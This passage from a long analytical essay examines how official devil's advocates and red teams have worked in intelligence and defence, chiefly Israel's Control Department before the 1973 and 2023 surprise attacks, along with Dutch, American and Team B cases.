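The critics in these experiments were all new to the role. Greitemeyer's students argued assigned positions for nine minutes on each of four problems, and Schweiger's managers used their method only a few times. Both groups got better at it, but no laboratory experiment has had people listen to the same devil's advocate regularly for years. These experiments therefore don't show whether the critic would keep improving or colleagues would stop listening.

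The students who chose a pilot also had little at stake. They received nine euros and a chance to win a music voucher, and they had no careers to protect, no department to represent and no months of work invested in a plan. A real devil's advocate may have to criticize the person who decides on his next promotion. That could make him hold back, but it could also make the role more useful than it looks in experiments, because a lieutenant colonel who would never volunteer an objection may raise one if it is his assignment. Experiments may not show this benefit, since a student in a laboratory has little to fear from objecting, whether assigned to or not.

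Above all, these groups had no boss. Their members were equals who usually had to reach agreement, like most of the committees in the Bower experiment that George relied on. A president can listen to a devil's advocate and still do what he had already planned. The nearest evidence comes from a 1998 study by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite. When the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, groups decided better under a leader who encouraged participation than under one who directed the discussion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that directive leaders discourage people from expressing disagreement, so nobody corrects the leader's mistake. The 1998 study did not test whether an assigned critic can change the mind of a leader who has already chosen.

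## What has Israel's devil's advocate office achieved since 1973?

Israeli military intelligence has employed a devil's advocate for half a century, whereas no laboratory study has had people listen to the same one for years. Its Control Department reviews the work of the army's intelligence analysts and argues against it. The press calls the department the Devil's Advocate Unit or Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The army set it up after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel on October 6, 1973. Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023 also surprised Israel, although the head of the department had warned four times in the preceding weeks that a confrontation was coming.

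### The surprise of 1973

In 1973 Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, was solely responsible for warning the government of war. Its leaders assumed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai until it could neutralize the Israeli air force, and that it lacked the long-range aircraft to attack Israeli bases. Israelis still call this assumption "the conception". As Bar-Joseph explains in *Between Two Failures* (2025), it had a sound basis. Excellent sources in Egypt told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the Egyptian high command thought the same way.

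The assumption that Egypt would not attack without the aircraft stopped being true in late October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that he wanted to go to war without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad's sources passed this on, along with a record of the meeting. Aman's head, Eli Zeira, and his chief Egypt analyst, Yona Bandman, still refused to give up the assumption. In April 1973 the sources warned of an attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed it because Syria wanted to strengthen its air defenses first, and the apparent false alarm made the assumption seem more credible. In early October, Aman explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. When too many signs did not fit an exercise, it attributed them to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack.

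Bar-Joseph describes a divided agency, contrary to the popular image of groupthink. Several branch heads thought the evidence pointed to war. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section in Bandman's own branch, was convinced of it for a week and said so in every forum he could. Officers were mostly free to express such views inside the building. But when Zeira briefed the ministers, he told them flatly that war was not on the agenda and left out the disagreement. He also let them think that two special listening devices on Egyptian communications were switched on and picking up nothing alarming, when he had ordered his staff not to activate them.

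Authentic dissent therefore existed in 1973, but it did not reach the decision-makers. Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. Yosef Kuperwasser (2007) recounts in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the Agranat Commission recommended an intelligence adviser who would coordinate the agencies and give the prime minister a unified opinion. The agencies opposed the idea, prime ministers did not want a go-between, and a few short-lived attempts had no lasting effect.

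The commission also wanted several bodies to assess intelligence, so that the government would no longer depend on Aman alone. The state did adopt this recommendation, and the army's regional commands, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry began to produce their own assessments. Kuperwasser's *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of October 7* (2025) lists three further safeguards that Aman developed. The first was the Control Department. The second was the "different opinion" memo, in which anyone who disagrees with an official assessment can, and in principle must, put the disagreement in writing for wide circulation. Aman introduced it in response to the case of Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the Southern Command whose warnings went unheeded just before the 1973 war. The third was a list of enemy actions that would oblige Aman to issue a warning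 even if they had an innocent explanation.

### How the department works

According to Kuperwasser's 2007 account, Israel's devil's advocate department regularly criticizes the work of the analysis divisions and writes papers against their conclusions. It also writes papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defense establishment considers unlikely. It does not wait for unanimity, unlike the system in the film *World War Z*, where an Israeli official explains that the tenth adviser has a duty to disagree when the other nine agree. The department's memos go directly to the office of the head of Aman and to all the major decision-makers, so the analysts it criticizes cannot stop them. This addresses the problem of 1973, when Zeira decided what the ministers would hear.

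Kuperwasser described the department's staff as very experienced, creative officers whom the analysts respected, and wrote that their conclusions received serious consideration. He knew the system well, since he had run Aman's Research Division for five years until 2006. But that division had been the department's main target, so he was also vouching for his own openness to criticism. He conceded that analysts rarely wrote "different opinion" memos, but thought this might be because the official assessment already took their views into account.

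The fullest history of the department is *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), in Hebrew, by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They report that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubt the department's value, but they argue that "without an institution of review, there is no culture of review". Analysts define themselves by their intellect and defend their conclusions accordingly, so it is unrealistic to expect them to find all their own blind spots.

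*Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the history for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, lists four approaches the department can take. As a devil's advocate, it argues against the division's conclusion. In a shadow assessment, it works through the same question separately and may reach the same conclusion. In alternative thinking, it looks for explanations or scenarios the analysts left out. In peer review, it checks their evidence and reasoning.

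Only the first of these requires the department to disagree. If a shadow assessment leads to a different conclusion, the disagreement is authentic because its writers believe that conclusion. Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers will take such a paper more seriously than one they regard as an exercise. A department that uses all four approaches therefore has to say which one each paper uses, or readers may treat everything it writes as contrived.

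The history describes several practical problems. Analysts often write so vaguely, or mix so many claims together, that a critic struggles to find a definite argument to attack. The department's job is to unsettle people, which strains its relations with the Research Division. If analysts keep it out of their routine discussions, it learns of developments late and makes factual mistakes, which give them a reason to dismiss it. It also has to choose between covering many subjects superficially and knowing a few well. The history recommends more dialogue with the analysts, so that criticism feels less personal. This would probably improve the department's information, though a critic who depends on the analysts' goodwill may also become gentler.

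They also find that the department is more effective when the head of Aman trusts the officer who runs it. This is a problem for a safeguard created in response to the failure of 1973, when the head of Aman, Eli Zeira, was himself the main obstacle. A Control Department could have bypassed Zeira when it sent out its papers, but he would still have argued against them in cabinet.

### The withdrawal from Lebanon

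The best-documented case of the Control Department's dissent concerns Lebanon. By 2000, Israeli troops had been there for 18 years and were fighting Hezbollah, a Shiite movement backed by Iran, in a "security zone" they held in the south. Ehud Barak had promised during his election campaign to bring them home. The BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon* (2020), by the retired colonel and former Aman analyst Raphael Bouchnik-Chen, describes how the intelligence assessments differed. The Research Division expected the situation to deteriorate after a withdrawal, with Hezbollah possibly posing a severe threat to the Galilee in northern Israel. The Control Department replied that leaving would help produce a kind of armistice, because Hezbollah wanted to join the Lebanese political system.

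The head of the department at the time, whom the press identifies only as Colonel K., explained his reasoning at a debate in 2015. He had believed that Hezbollah, despite its public statements, did not want Israel to leave Lebanon. Hezbollah justified its existence by resisting the occupation, and as long as Israeli soldiers stayed, it could inflict losses on them and present itself as the great fighter against Israel. He thought a withdrawal would be "a colossal disaster" for Hezbollah, and that Israel should therefore withdraw.

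The department was more optimistic than the analysts in this case, whereas people usually expect a devil's advocate to argue the worst case. The dissent also seems to have been authentic, because K. still explained it as his own belief fifteen years later.

Barak withdrew the army on May 24, 2000, about six weeks ahead of schedule. Bouchnik-Chen suggests that he may have accepted the department's assessment over the Research Division's, which the chief of staff, Shaul Mofaz, supported. If he did, this would be the department's greatest success in changing policy. But Bouchnik-Chen also cites a book by Amos Gilboa, a former head of Aman's analysis department, who found that Barak made the fundamental decisions without consulting intelligence. Aman was not in Barak's planning group. In a letter dated February 27, 2000, which Ynet has published, Aman's head, Amos Malka, complained that nobody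 had asked Aman for a focused assessment before the government discussed the withdrawal. Barak had promised during his campaign to withdraw and did not ask for the main assessment, so he is unlikely to have needed a dissent from it, and K.'s paper probably did no more than reassure him.

It is also hard to say whether K. was right. Hezbollah used the territory to build fortifications, tunnels and a growing arsenal of rockets, and in the 2006 war it fired thousands of them at northern Israel. This was close to what the Research Division had feared. But in the six years between the withdrawal and that war, Israel no longer lost soldiers to ambushes in the security zone. Bouchnik-Chen thinks the withdrawal left Israel worse off, but to establish this he would need to know how strong Hezbollah would have become if the army had stayed.

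His stronger criticism is that nobody in Israeli intelligence considered whether Hezbollah was deceiving them. They saw it as an authentic Lebanese organization whose main aim was to remove foreign forces, despite its ideology and its Iranian sponsors. The department disagreed with the analysts' conclusion, arguing that Hezbollah would turn to Lebanese politics once it lost its cause, but this argument relied on much the same view of the organization. Dialectical inquiry, which starts from opposite assumptions, might have exposed this shared assumption.

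### A missile, a reactor and the Arab Spring

Former senior officers of the department recount three other cases. Kuperwasser's 2025 article offers three categories that are useful for comparing them: secrets (physical facts that an enemy hides), riddles (such as what a leader is thinking), and mysteries (situations that could still develop in several directions).

During the war in the summer of 2006, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off the Lebanese coast and killed four of its crew. The crew had not activated the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did have Iranian surface-to-sea missiles. The article presents this as one of several times the department had an impact. The department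 was clearly right, on a question that the available reports could have settled. But the ship's system was still off, so the case is better evidence that the department can find errors than that it can correct them.

The Syrian nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007, was also a secret. Once someone suspects a particular building, collectors can photograph it and look for a source who has been inside, so a critic can help by getting analysts to ask about it. The Arab Spring was a mystery, because in late 2010 nobody in Cairo or Tunis had made a decision to hold a revolution that collectors could have discovered. A department that had warned of popular uprisings in general could not have said which government would fall or when. INSS calls the Arab Spring a surprise, and it surprised most of the world's intelligence services too.

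Four cases in fifty years, chosen by people who worked in the department, cannot establish a success rate. Sternberg and his co-authors think a success rate would be the wrong measure anyway. They judge the department by whether it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence, which pushes the Research Division to sharpen its work and admit its assumptions. They have good reason to use this standard, because an office that must argue against the majority will often be wrong. But the standard is very easy to meet unless someone checks whether the analysts' papers changed after the criticism.

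### Before the attack of 2023

The Control Department was losing influence well before 2023. Kuperwasser, who had described it favorably in 2007, wrote in 2025 that people had come to pay less attention to its messages over the years, mainly because they realized that its contrary assessments did not necessarily reflect what its staff believed. Nemeth found the same weakness in her devil's advocates.

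Tamir Hayman, who led Aman from 2018 to 2021, decided to turn the department into a civilian body. Civilians have less reason to worry about their next promotion, and they can stay longer than officers who change jobs every few years. They may also have less authority in an organization run by generals. It is unclear how far the change went, because press reports about September 2023 still describe the head of the department as an officer.

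The department was also very small for its task. Its historians say that its few staff cannot read everything collected by the intelligence system they are supposed to review, which now gathers far more than before, and that they have fallen behind in technical skill while their colleagues put more trust in automated analysis. Attempts to set up similar units in the Mossad and in the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, failed, as did attempts at a joint unit for the whole intelligence community.

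The other safeguards from the 1970s had weakened as well. At least five bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. In theory this was the kind of redundancy that George admired, but they used similar information and methods, so their errors were correlated and all of them were wrong. Kuperwasser believes that the list of warning signs had been out of use for a long time. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eiran argue in *How Did the Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?* that giving warning had gradually stopped being the central idea of both Aman and Israeli security doctrine. Herzi Halevi, who was head of Aman in 2015 and the army's chief of staff in October 2023, said in 2015 that the role of intelligence in war had moved from classic warning to supporting the forces during the fighting.

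By then Israel had a new conception, that Hamas was deterred. Its leaders supposedly wanted to consolidate their rule in Gaza and improve living conditions, and had supposedly learned from a round of fighting in May 2021 that rocket attacks were not worthwhile. In September 2022, Aman's new head, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that Gaza would be quiet for at least five years. Haliva also supported the publication of the Control Department's history, so he certainly knew about the idea of a devil's advocate.

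### The warnings of September 2023

The public account of the department's warnings comes from a letter that its head, whom the press has not named, wrote on December 3, after the attack. Channel 12 reported on the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes it. The department head wrote two papers, dated September 21 and 26, which he says went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He also presented his argument at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on September 26 and at a weekly debate before the head of Aman the next day, ten days before the attack.

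His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. Most of his colleagues thought Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas saw deep changes under way that threatened its position, especially progress toward normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and signs that the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank, was recovering. Hamas therefore had a reason to act before these changes went further.

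This was a good argument about motive, but as reported, it included no date, location or form of attack. A "confrontation" with Hamas had usually meant a few days of rockets and air strikes, so a reader could have agreed with both papers and still expected only that, not thousands of fighters crossing the fence and seizing towns. The letter is also the author's own account, written when everyone in Israeli intelligence had to explain what they had done.

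People with no connection to the Control Department did describe a ground attack, though accounts of October 7 often mix their warnings with the department's. The soldiers who watched the border, most of them young women, reported that Hamas was training more intensively, driving convoys of armed men near the fence and studying the army's surveillance equipment. One later testified that it was "clear to everyone that something was about to happen". Bar-Joseph cites evidence that intelligence staff at the Gaza Division, which guarded that border, tended to belittle these reports, and other evidence that the division took them in but they got lost on the way to higher levels.

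Aman had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale invasion, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and received the latest version in spring 2022. A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, noticed that Hamas was practicing for this kind of attack. IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes an email that "Sergeant V." sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers in late September or early October. She wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that the time had come to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

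A third warning was a September 19 document titled "Detailed Training". According to The Media Line's *IDF Ignored Warning of Hamas Attack Weeks Before October 7*, it drew on Unit 8200 intelligence and estimated that Hamas meant to take 200 to 250 hostages. Hamas took 251. The JC's *IDF reportedly warned of huge Hamas attack three weeks before October 7* adds that at least some senior intelligence officials knew of the document, though the original report did not identify them.

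The Control Department issued its first paper two days after the date on that document. The department had a theory of why Hamas would fight soon and could reach every decision-maker in the country, while Sergeant V. and the Gaza Division had evidence of how Hamas would fight but reached only a few officers. As in a hidden profile, nobody had combined the theory with the evidence. Nobody published a "different opinion" memo before the attack, although Kuperwasser points out that Sergeant V. could have used one to reach senior officers. It would have gone to the top and required a response.

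### Why the department's warning failed

Kuperwasser's explanation, that readers had stopped believing the department meant what it wrote, makes the department at least partly responsible. A general who received the paper of September 21 could not easily tell whether its author was alarmed or just doing his job. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the department disagreed with the analysts about Hamas's intentions, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, only low-ranking individuals challenged the conception. Both articles appeared in 2025, after the press had reported on the two papers. The papers cannot have made much of an impression if such well-informed writers overlooked or doubted them.

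The department might also have done more with material that others had. A shadow assessment of what Hamas would need to carry out the Jericho Wall plan would have been far more useful than another argument about motives. The public record does not show whether the department's staff had seen the plan or the September 19 document, and an office of its size could easily have missed both.

In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Janice Gross Stein (2024) holds the people who received the warnings responsible, arguing that civilian leaders' worldviews and political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore what intelligence officers tell them. A good deal of evidence supports this. Bar-Joseph writes that since 2009 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to keep Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority. Between March and July 2023, Aman sent Netanyahu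 four letters warning that Israel's internal conflict over the courts was weakening deterrence. Netanyahu said publicly that such warnings were exaggerated.

But politics cannot be the whole explanation. The four letters were about Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and left out Gaza. The generals also believed that Hamas was deterred, and they had no obvious political reason to. Two weeks before the attack, the Mossad wrote that Hamas's leaders in Gaza were not seeking a military confrontation, according to Israel National News. A minister who compared the Control Department's paper with the rest of his intelligence would have found that nearly everyone else disagreed with it.

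The most damaging evidence about the readers concerns the army itself. At about the time of the department's first paper, the head of the Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. This was an ideal opportunity for the Control Department, but Kuperwasser reports that Aman gave the job to the head of the Palestinian section in the Research Division, who concluded that there was no reason to change the assessment. A commander had asked for an independent check and the assessment's own supporters carried it out, which is one of George's nine malfunctions.

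The remaining explanation is that the warning was too general to act on, and this is convincing as a reason not to mobilize. Israel could not have kept the Gaza border on full alert indefinitely just because one office thought a confrontation was likely "soon", and the army was already moving troops to the West Bank. It is also unclear how often the department had sent out similar warnings that came to nothing, which affects how seriously readers should have taken this one.

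However, the papers were specific enough to justify a smaller response. Someone could have asked what Israel would expect to see if Hamas were preparing for war, and then sent people to look. They would have found the observers' reports, the sergeant's emails and a large exercise that Hamas had held on September 12, three months earlier in the year than usual. The department could present its argument to everyone, but apparently nobody had to answer it. Unlike the planners in Schweiger's experiments, who needed their critics' consent, Haliva and the analysts could listen to the department on September 27 and carry on as before.

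The department could do even less on the night of the attack. The army's inquiry found at least five warning signs in those hours, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Hamas phones, but officials explained them as harmless, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Kuperwasser says nobody held a proper intelligence assessment that night, so a critic had no meeting at which to object.

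He also uses simple arithmetic to show what a critic might have said. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the signs meant a limited ground attack, and that if they did, there was a 70 percent chance that it was not imminent. The chance of an imminent attack was then 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percent. An analyst could have considered an attack unlikely and still recommended waking the commanders, because 9 percent is a very high risk when the result could be a massacre. The numbers are only illustrative, but nobody presented the question this way that night.

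### Inquiries and reforms

*IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the army's main findings, published in early 2025, renewed calls for a wider investigation that would include the politicians. The army found an "absence of criticism, doubt and argument" in the culture of intelligence research (quoted in Bar-Joseph). Aman's internal inquiry blamed groupthink and failures of imagination. An analyst in Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7* thought that the inquiry missed the point and showed an organization still stuck in the same mindset. Israel had set up the Control Department fifty years earlier to supply criticism and doubt, but the department was not enough to create the culture that its historians hoped for.

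Kuperwasser writes that the system firmly suppressed intelligence officers who dared to voice a different opinion, and that dissent took great courage. In June 2023, long after he had retired from the army, he published a paper urging Israel to demilitarize Gaza. When he presented it to decision-makers, they told him that every professional was convinced that Hamas was deterred. An official devil's advocate may even make dissent easier to suppress, since senior officers can point to the department as proof that they welcome disagreement.

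In November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several generals, including Haliva and Finkelman, from reserve service over their part in the failure. Finkelman was the commander who had asked for the assessment to be checked. If officers conclude that his request made no difference to how he was treated, the dismissals will not encourage them to make similar requests.

Changes to the review system have been more modest. Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that Aman and the Shin Bet had begun to strengthen internal review, and that similar work was under way for the whole intelligence community. He wants analysts to explain their reasoning in every assessment, state how likely the assessment is to be right, and mention anything that still bothers them. He also thinks that artificial intelligence could search an agency's files for forgotten documents such as Jericho Wall, find contradictions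 between new information and the accepted view, and propose explanations that human analysts avoid.

He has also changed his mind about the structure. In 2007 he saw no practical disadvantage in leaving national intelligence assessment to the army, but he now suggests giving part of it to a national body outside Aman. A history of the department had already raised the question of whether the review office should move to the national level and have a basis in law, which would make it less dependent on the head of Aman. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) said Israel had only just begun its process of learning lessons.

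The reforms the Israeli press reported in July 2026 mostly concern intelligence in the field. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes an effort to bring intelligence closer to the fighting units and to overcome the arrogance that contributed to the failure. *Lessons of October 7* (Hacohen and Nisani, 2026) reports that the army is doubling the number of intelligence officers in its battalions. These changes should make it easier for a border observer or a sergeant with specific evidence to find a senior officer who will listen.

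## What is the record of red teams and dissent offices elsewhere?

Israel's Control Department challenges written assessments. Other governments have also used critics to challenge a plan, as the red force in a war game does, or an overall view of an adversary, as outside experts did for the CIA in 1976. Critics who test a plan or a defense are the easiest to judge, because their attack either succeeds or fails. It may take years to learn whether a critic of an assessment was right, and a dispute about an adversary's ultimate aims may not be settled until that adversary's archives open.

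| Body | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch devil's advocate, since 2008 | Assessments, later the whole intelligence process | Grew into a quality-assurance office |
| Reviews before the bin Laden raid, 2011 | One assessment | The president treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid |
| Red force in Millennium Challenge, 2002 | A plan | It sank the fleet, and the controllers restarted the game under tighter rules |
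| Team B, 1976 | A picture of an adversary | Soviet archives later contradicted its main conclusions |
| CIA Red Cell, since 2001 | Pictures of many adversaries, and American assumptions | Most of its papers are secret |

### The Dutch devil's advocate

The best-documented counterpart to the Israeli department is in the Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service, which created the post of devil's advocate in 2008. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, describes its history in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. The devil's advocate has a small team and full access to information, and reports directly to the director. At first the team reviewed dozens of finished papers a year. It discussed each review with the analysts and sometimes worked through scenarios or rival explanations of the same evidence.

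The office then began to study how the service produced its papers, including how far they relied on information from foreign allies and whether the analysts' methods worked. When budgets shrank after 2012, it designed a system for matching money to intelligence needs and collecting customers' opinions. *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)* (Claver and van de Meeberg, 2021) describes the result as a critical review of the whole intelligence cycle, which shows managers how well the service is performing.

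This wider job lets the office find faults that reviewing any single paper would not reveal. For example, it might notice that ten papers all rest on one ally's reporting and so could all be wrong, as the Israeli agencies watching Gaza all were in 2023.

But the office also helps managers allocate money, which can conflict with its role as a critic. Claver acknowledges that some departments saw its findings as management oversight rather than peer review. Analysts have good reason to hide a weakness if they think admitting it may lead to losing staff. George kept his custodian out of other jobs to avoid this sort of conflict. Claver credits steady support from senior leaders with protecting the office, so, like the Israeli department, it depends on their goodwill.

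The Dutch office is also free to agree with the assessments it reviews. Claver cites the research on authentic dissent and describes the aim as testing an assessment's logic, not proving it wrong. He warns of "contrarian fatigue" among colleagues if the critic overdoes it. The freedom to agree should make the office more credible than one that always argues the opposite. Its newest task is to check the data, models and algorithms that analysts increasingly rely on, which requires technical skills that a reviewer of written papers does not need.

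It is hard to say whether any of this has improved Dutch intelligence. The published accounts come from insiders, and Claver's article does not name an assessment that the office changed or an error that it caught. He calls the system an "enduring mechanism for learning", but directors may have kept it because it gives them useful information about their own organization, even if it does not make assessments more accurate.

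### Before the bin Laden raid

By the spring of 2011, CIA analysts had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there. They had no photograph of his face or recording of his voice from the compound. Several groups checked the evidence. Michael Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, organized the last review days before the raid, using analysts who had not worked on the hunt. According to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), Leiter had argued that without such a review, investigators would later ask why nobody had done one.

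Bergen reports that Leiter's analysts put the chance that bin Laden was there at 40 to 60 percent. In Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA's bin Laden team gives 95 percent, most officials give about 80, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, gives 60. They all had much the same evidence. Morell thought the differences came from experience, since some analysts had recently succeeded against al-Qaeda, while others remembered how wrong the CIA had been about Iraqi weapons.

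President Obama told his advisers that the odds were fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid anyway, and American commandos killed bin Laden in the compound on May 2. Obama later complained to Bowden that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty".

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser criticized this use of the numbers in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015). Disagreement among advisers does not make the odds even, and a president can combine their estimates. A simple average of 95, 80, 60 and 50 (the middle of the range from Leiter's team) is 71 percent. The estimates may not deserve equal weight, but 50 percent was near the low end of what his advisers believed.

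The mistake probably made no difference, because if a raid was worth the risk at 50 percent, it was also worth it at 71. The critics could therefore have changed the decision only by lowering the odds much further or by finding a better explanation for the compound. Even at 40 percent, bin Laden can still be the most likely of several possible residents.

The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide for Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* lists the CIA's alternative analyses before the raid as successful red teaming. They succeeded in that Obama heard serious doubts before he decided. But the believers were closer to the truth than the skeptics, and one event cannot show whether 40 percent was a sensible estimate.

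### Attacking a plan

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live exercises. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The command wanted to test new ways of fighting that relied on speed and superior information.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red force, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the American side, called Blue, to intercept his electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet approached, he struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

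The controllers refloated the fleet and restarted the game, which was defensible because thousands of real troops were waiting to practice a landing. But they restricted the red force. They told Van Riper to expose air defenses so that Blue could destroy them, and did not let him fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command of the red force in protest, and Blue won. The command's leaders denied at the time that they had fixed the result. The command later acknowledged in its final report that the controllers had limited the red force's freedom to the point that the outcome was scripted.

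The CFR guide lists the game among the misuses of red teams, although the red force itself had quickly done what a red team should do. After the restart, the command could have let Van Riper attack the same fleet again to see whether Blue had learned to stop him. Instead it did not allow him to fight properly, so Blue's victory was weak evidence that the new ways of fighting worked.

A red team can also find real problems that nobody then fixes. In *Red Team*, a recorded CFR discussion, Zenko describes a group of six or seven security experts, formed in 1995, who repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which did little to make the airlines improve before the hijackings of September 11, 2001.

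Government teams now do similar work on computer networks. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested two critical infrastructure organizations, and one failed to detect and quarantine the threat. An organization that fails such a test can fix the fault and ask for another test, which gives it a much clearer measure of improvement than any intelligence office has.

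### Team B

The most famous challenge to an intelligence assessment of an adversary followed a real failure. In the 1960s, US intelligence agencies repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the agencies were still too complacent and proposed that independent experts examine the same secret data. William Colby, the CIA's director, put the idea off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

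Team B consisted of three outside panels. Two examined technical questions, missile accuracy and air defenses. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives, and most of the controversy concerns its report. Bush explained the purpose in a memo attached to Stoertz's *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise* (1978). He wanted to find out whether people "known for their more somber views" could make a convincing enough case to change the official estimate.

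Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and might have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly. It accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. American strategy rested on the belief that neither side could win a nuclear war, and the panel thought the analysts had wrongly attributed the same belief to Moscow.

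The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) examined how the A-B Team exercise was run, without judging who was right. The committee approved of outside reviews in principle and praised the technical panels, whose members had a real exchange with the official analysts. It was much more critical of the panel on objectives, whose members represented one segment of opinion, which "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies also made the contest less equal by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked the conclusions to the press.

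Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to challenge the official view would naturally hold a different one, and that official committees tend toward consensus and inertia unless someone forces them to defend their reasoning. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing arguments without asking which is correct. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) likewise complained that the press and politicians had attacked his panel's motives and ignored the question of whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

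A chapter by the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It described a relentless military buildup just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. It also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a worrying sign, so neither finding such evidence nor failing to find it could have reassured the panel.

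Garthoff had been arguing against this view of Soviet intentions since the 1970s, so he was not a neutral judge. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reached a similar conclusion from Soviet documents. The Soviet program concentrated on missiles that could survive an attack and strike back, and gave much less priority to the accuracy needed to destroy American missiles in their silos. In interviews after the Cold War, senior Soviet officers also denied having sought the ability to strike first.

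The official US estimate of Soviet missile accuracy moved further from the truth after a Team B panel challenged it, although accuracy was one of the technical questions on which the Senate committee thought the process had worked well. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius within which half of a missile's warheads should land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. Before 1976, US agencies put this radius at about 470 meters for the newest Soviet missiles. The panel argued that the missiles were more accurate, and later estimates generally used about 400 meters. Soviet records give 650 to 700 meters, so even the pre-1976 estimate had overstated the missiles' accuracy.

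It is unclear how much Team B contributed to this. Podvig thinks that the panel influenced later estimates, while Garthoff attributes the changes to new evidence and calls the panel's direct effect small. Bush wrote that the outsiders had "some effect" but that the estimates had already been growing more somber for years. Through the leaks, Team B may have influenced the public argument more than it influenced the analysts.

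*From the Archives* (2025), published by NIPP, a research institute that favors strong nuclear forces, still defends Team B and credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits that it says continue today. Mirror-imaging is a real danger, and Team B could have been right to warn of it while being wrong about the Soviet Union. But the best evidence for the warning would be more accurate predictions by Team B.

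The case counts against the view that authentic dissent is enough. Pipes and his colleagues believed what they wrote, had full access to the data and argued forcefully. They had everything that Nemeth's role-players lacked, but they were mostly wrong. Moynihan had a good point that a one-sided panel can sharpen a debate, but someone has to argue the other side. The official analysts could not do this, because they held a wide range of views and had to produce one agreed text. Garthoff wrote that the government had really needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'", which George's custodian would have looked for.

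### The Red Cell and the 2004 law

The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet decided to set up a group of contrarian analysts, called the Red Cell. In an account that Isegoria reprints, his instructions began "Tell me things others don't", and he also wanted the group to make senior officials uncomfortable. The Red Cell started with terrorism. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that it later covered most regions and subjects, and that some analysts from other agencies have done temporary tours there. Rotation probably helps keep the group from becoming the same few people whom everyone expects to object.

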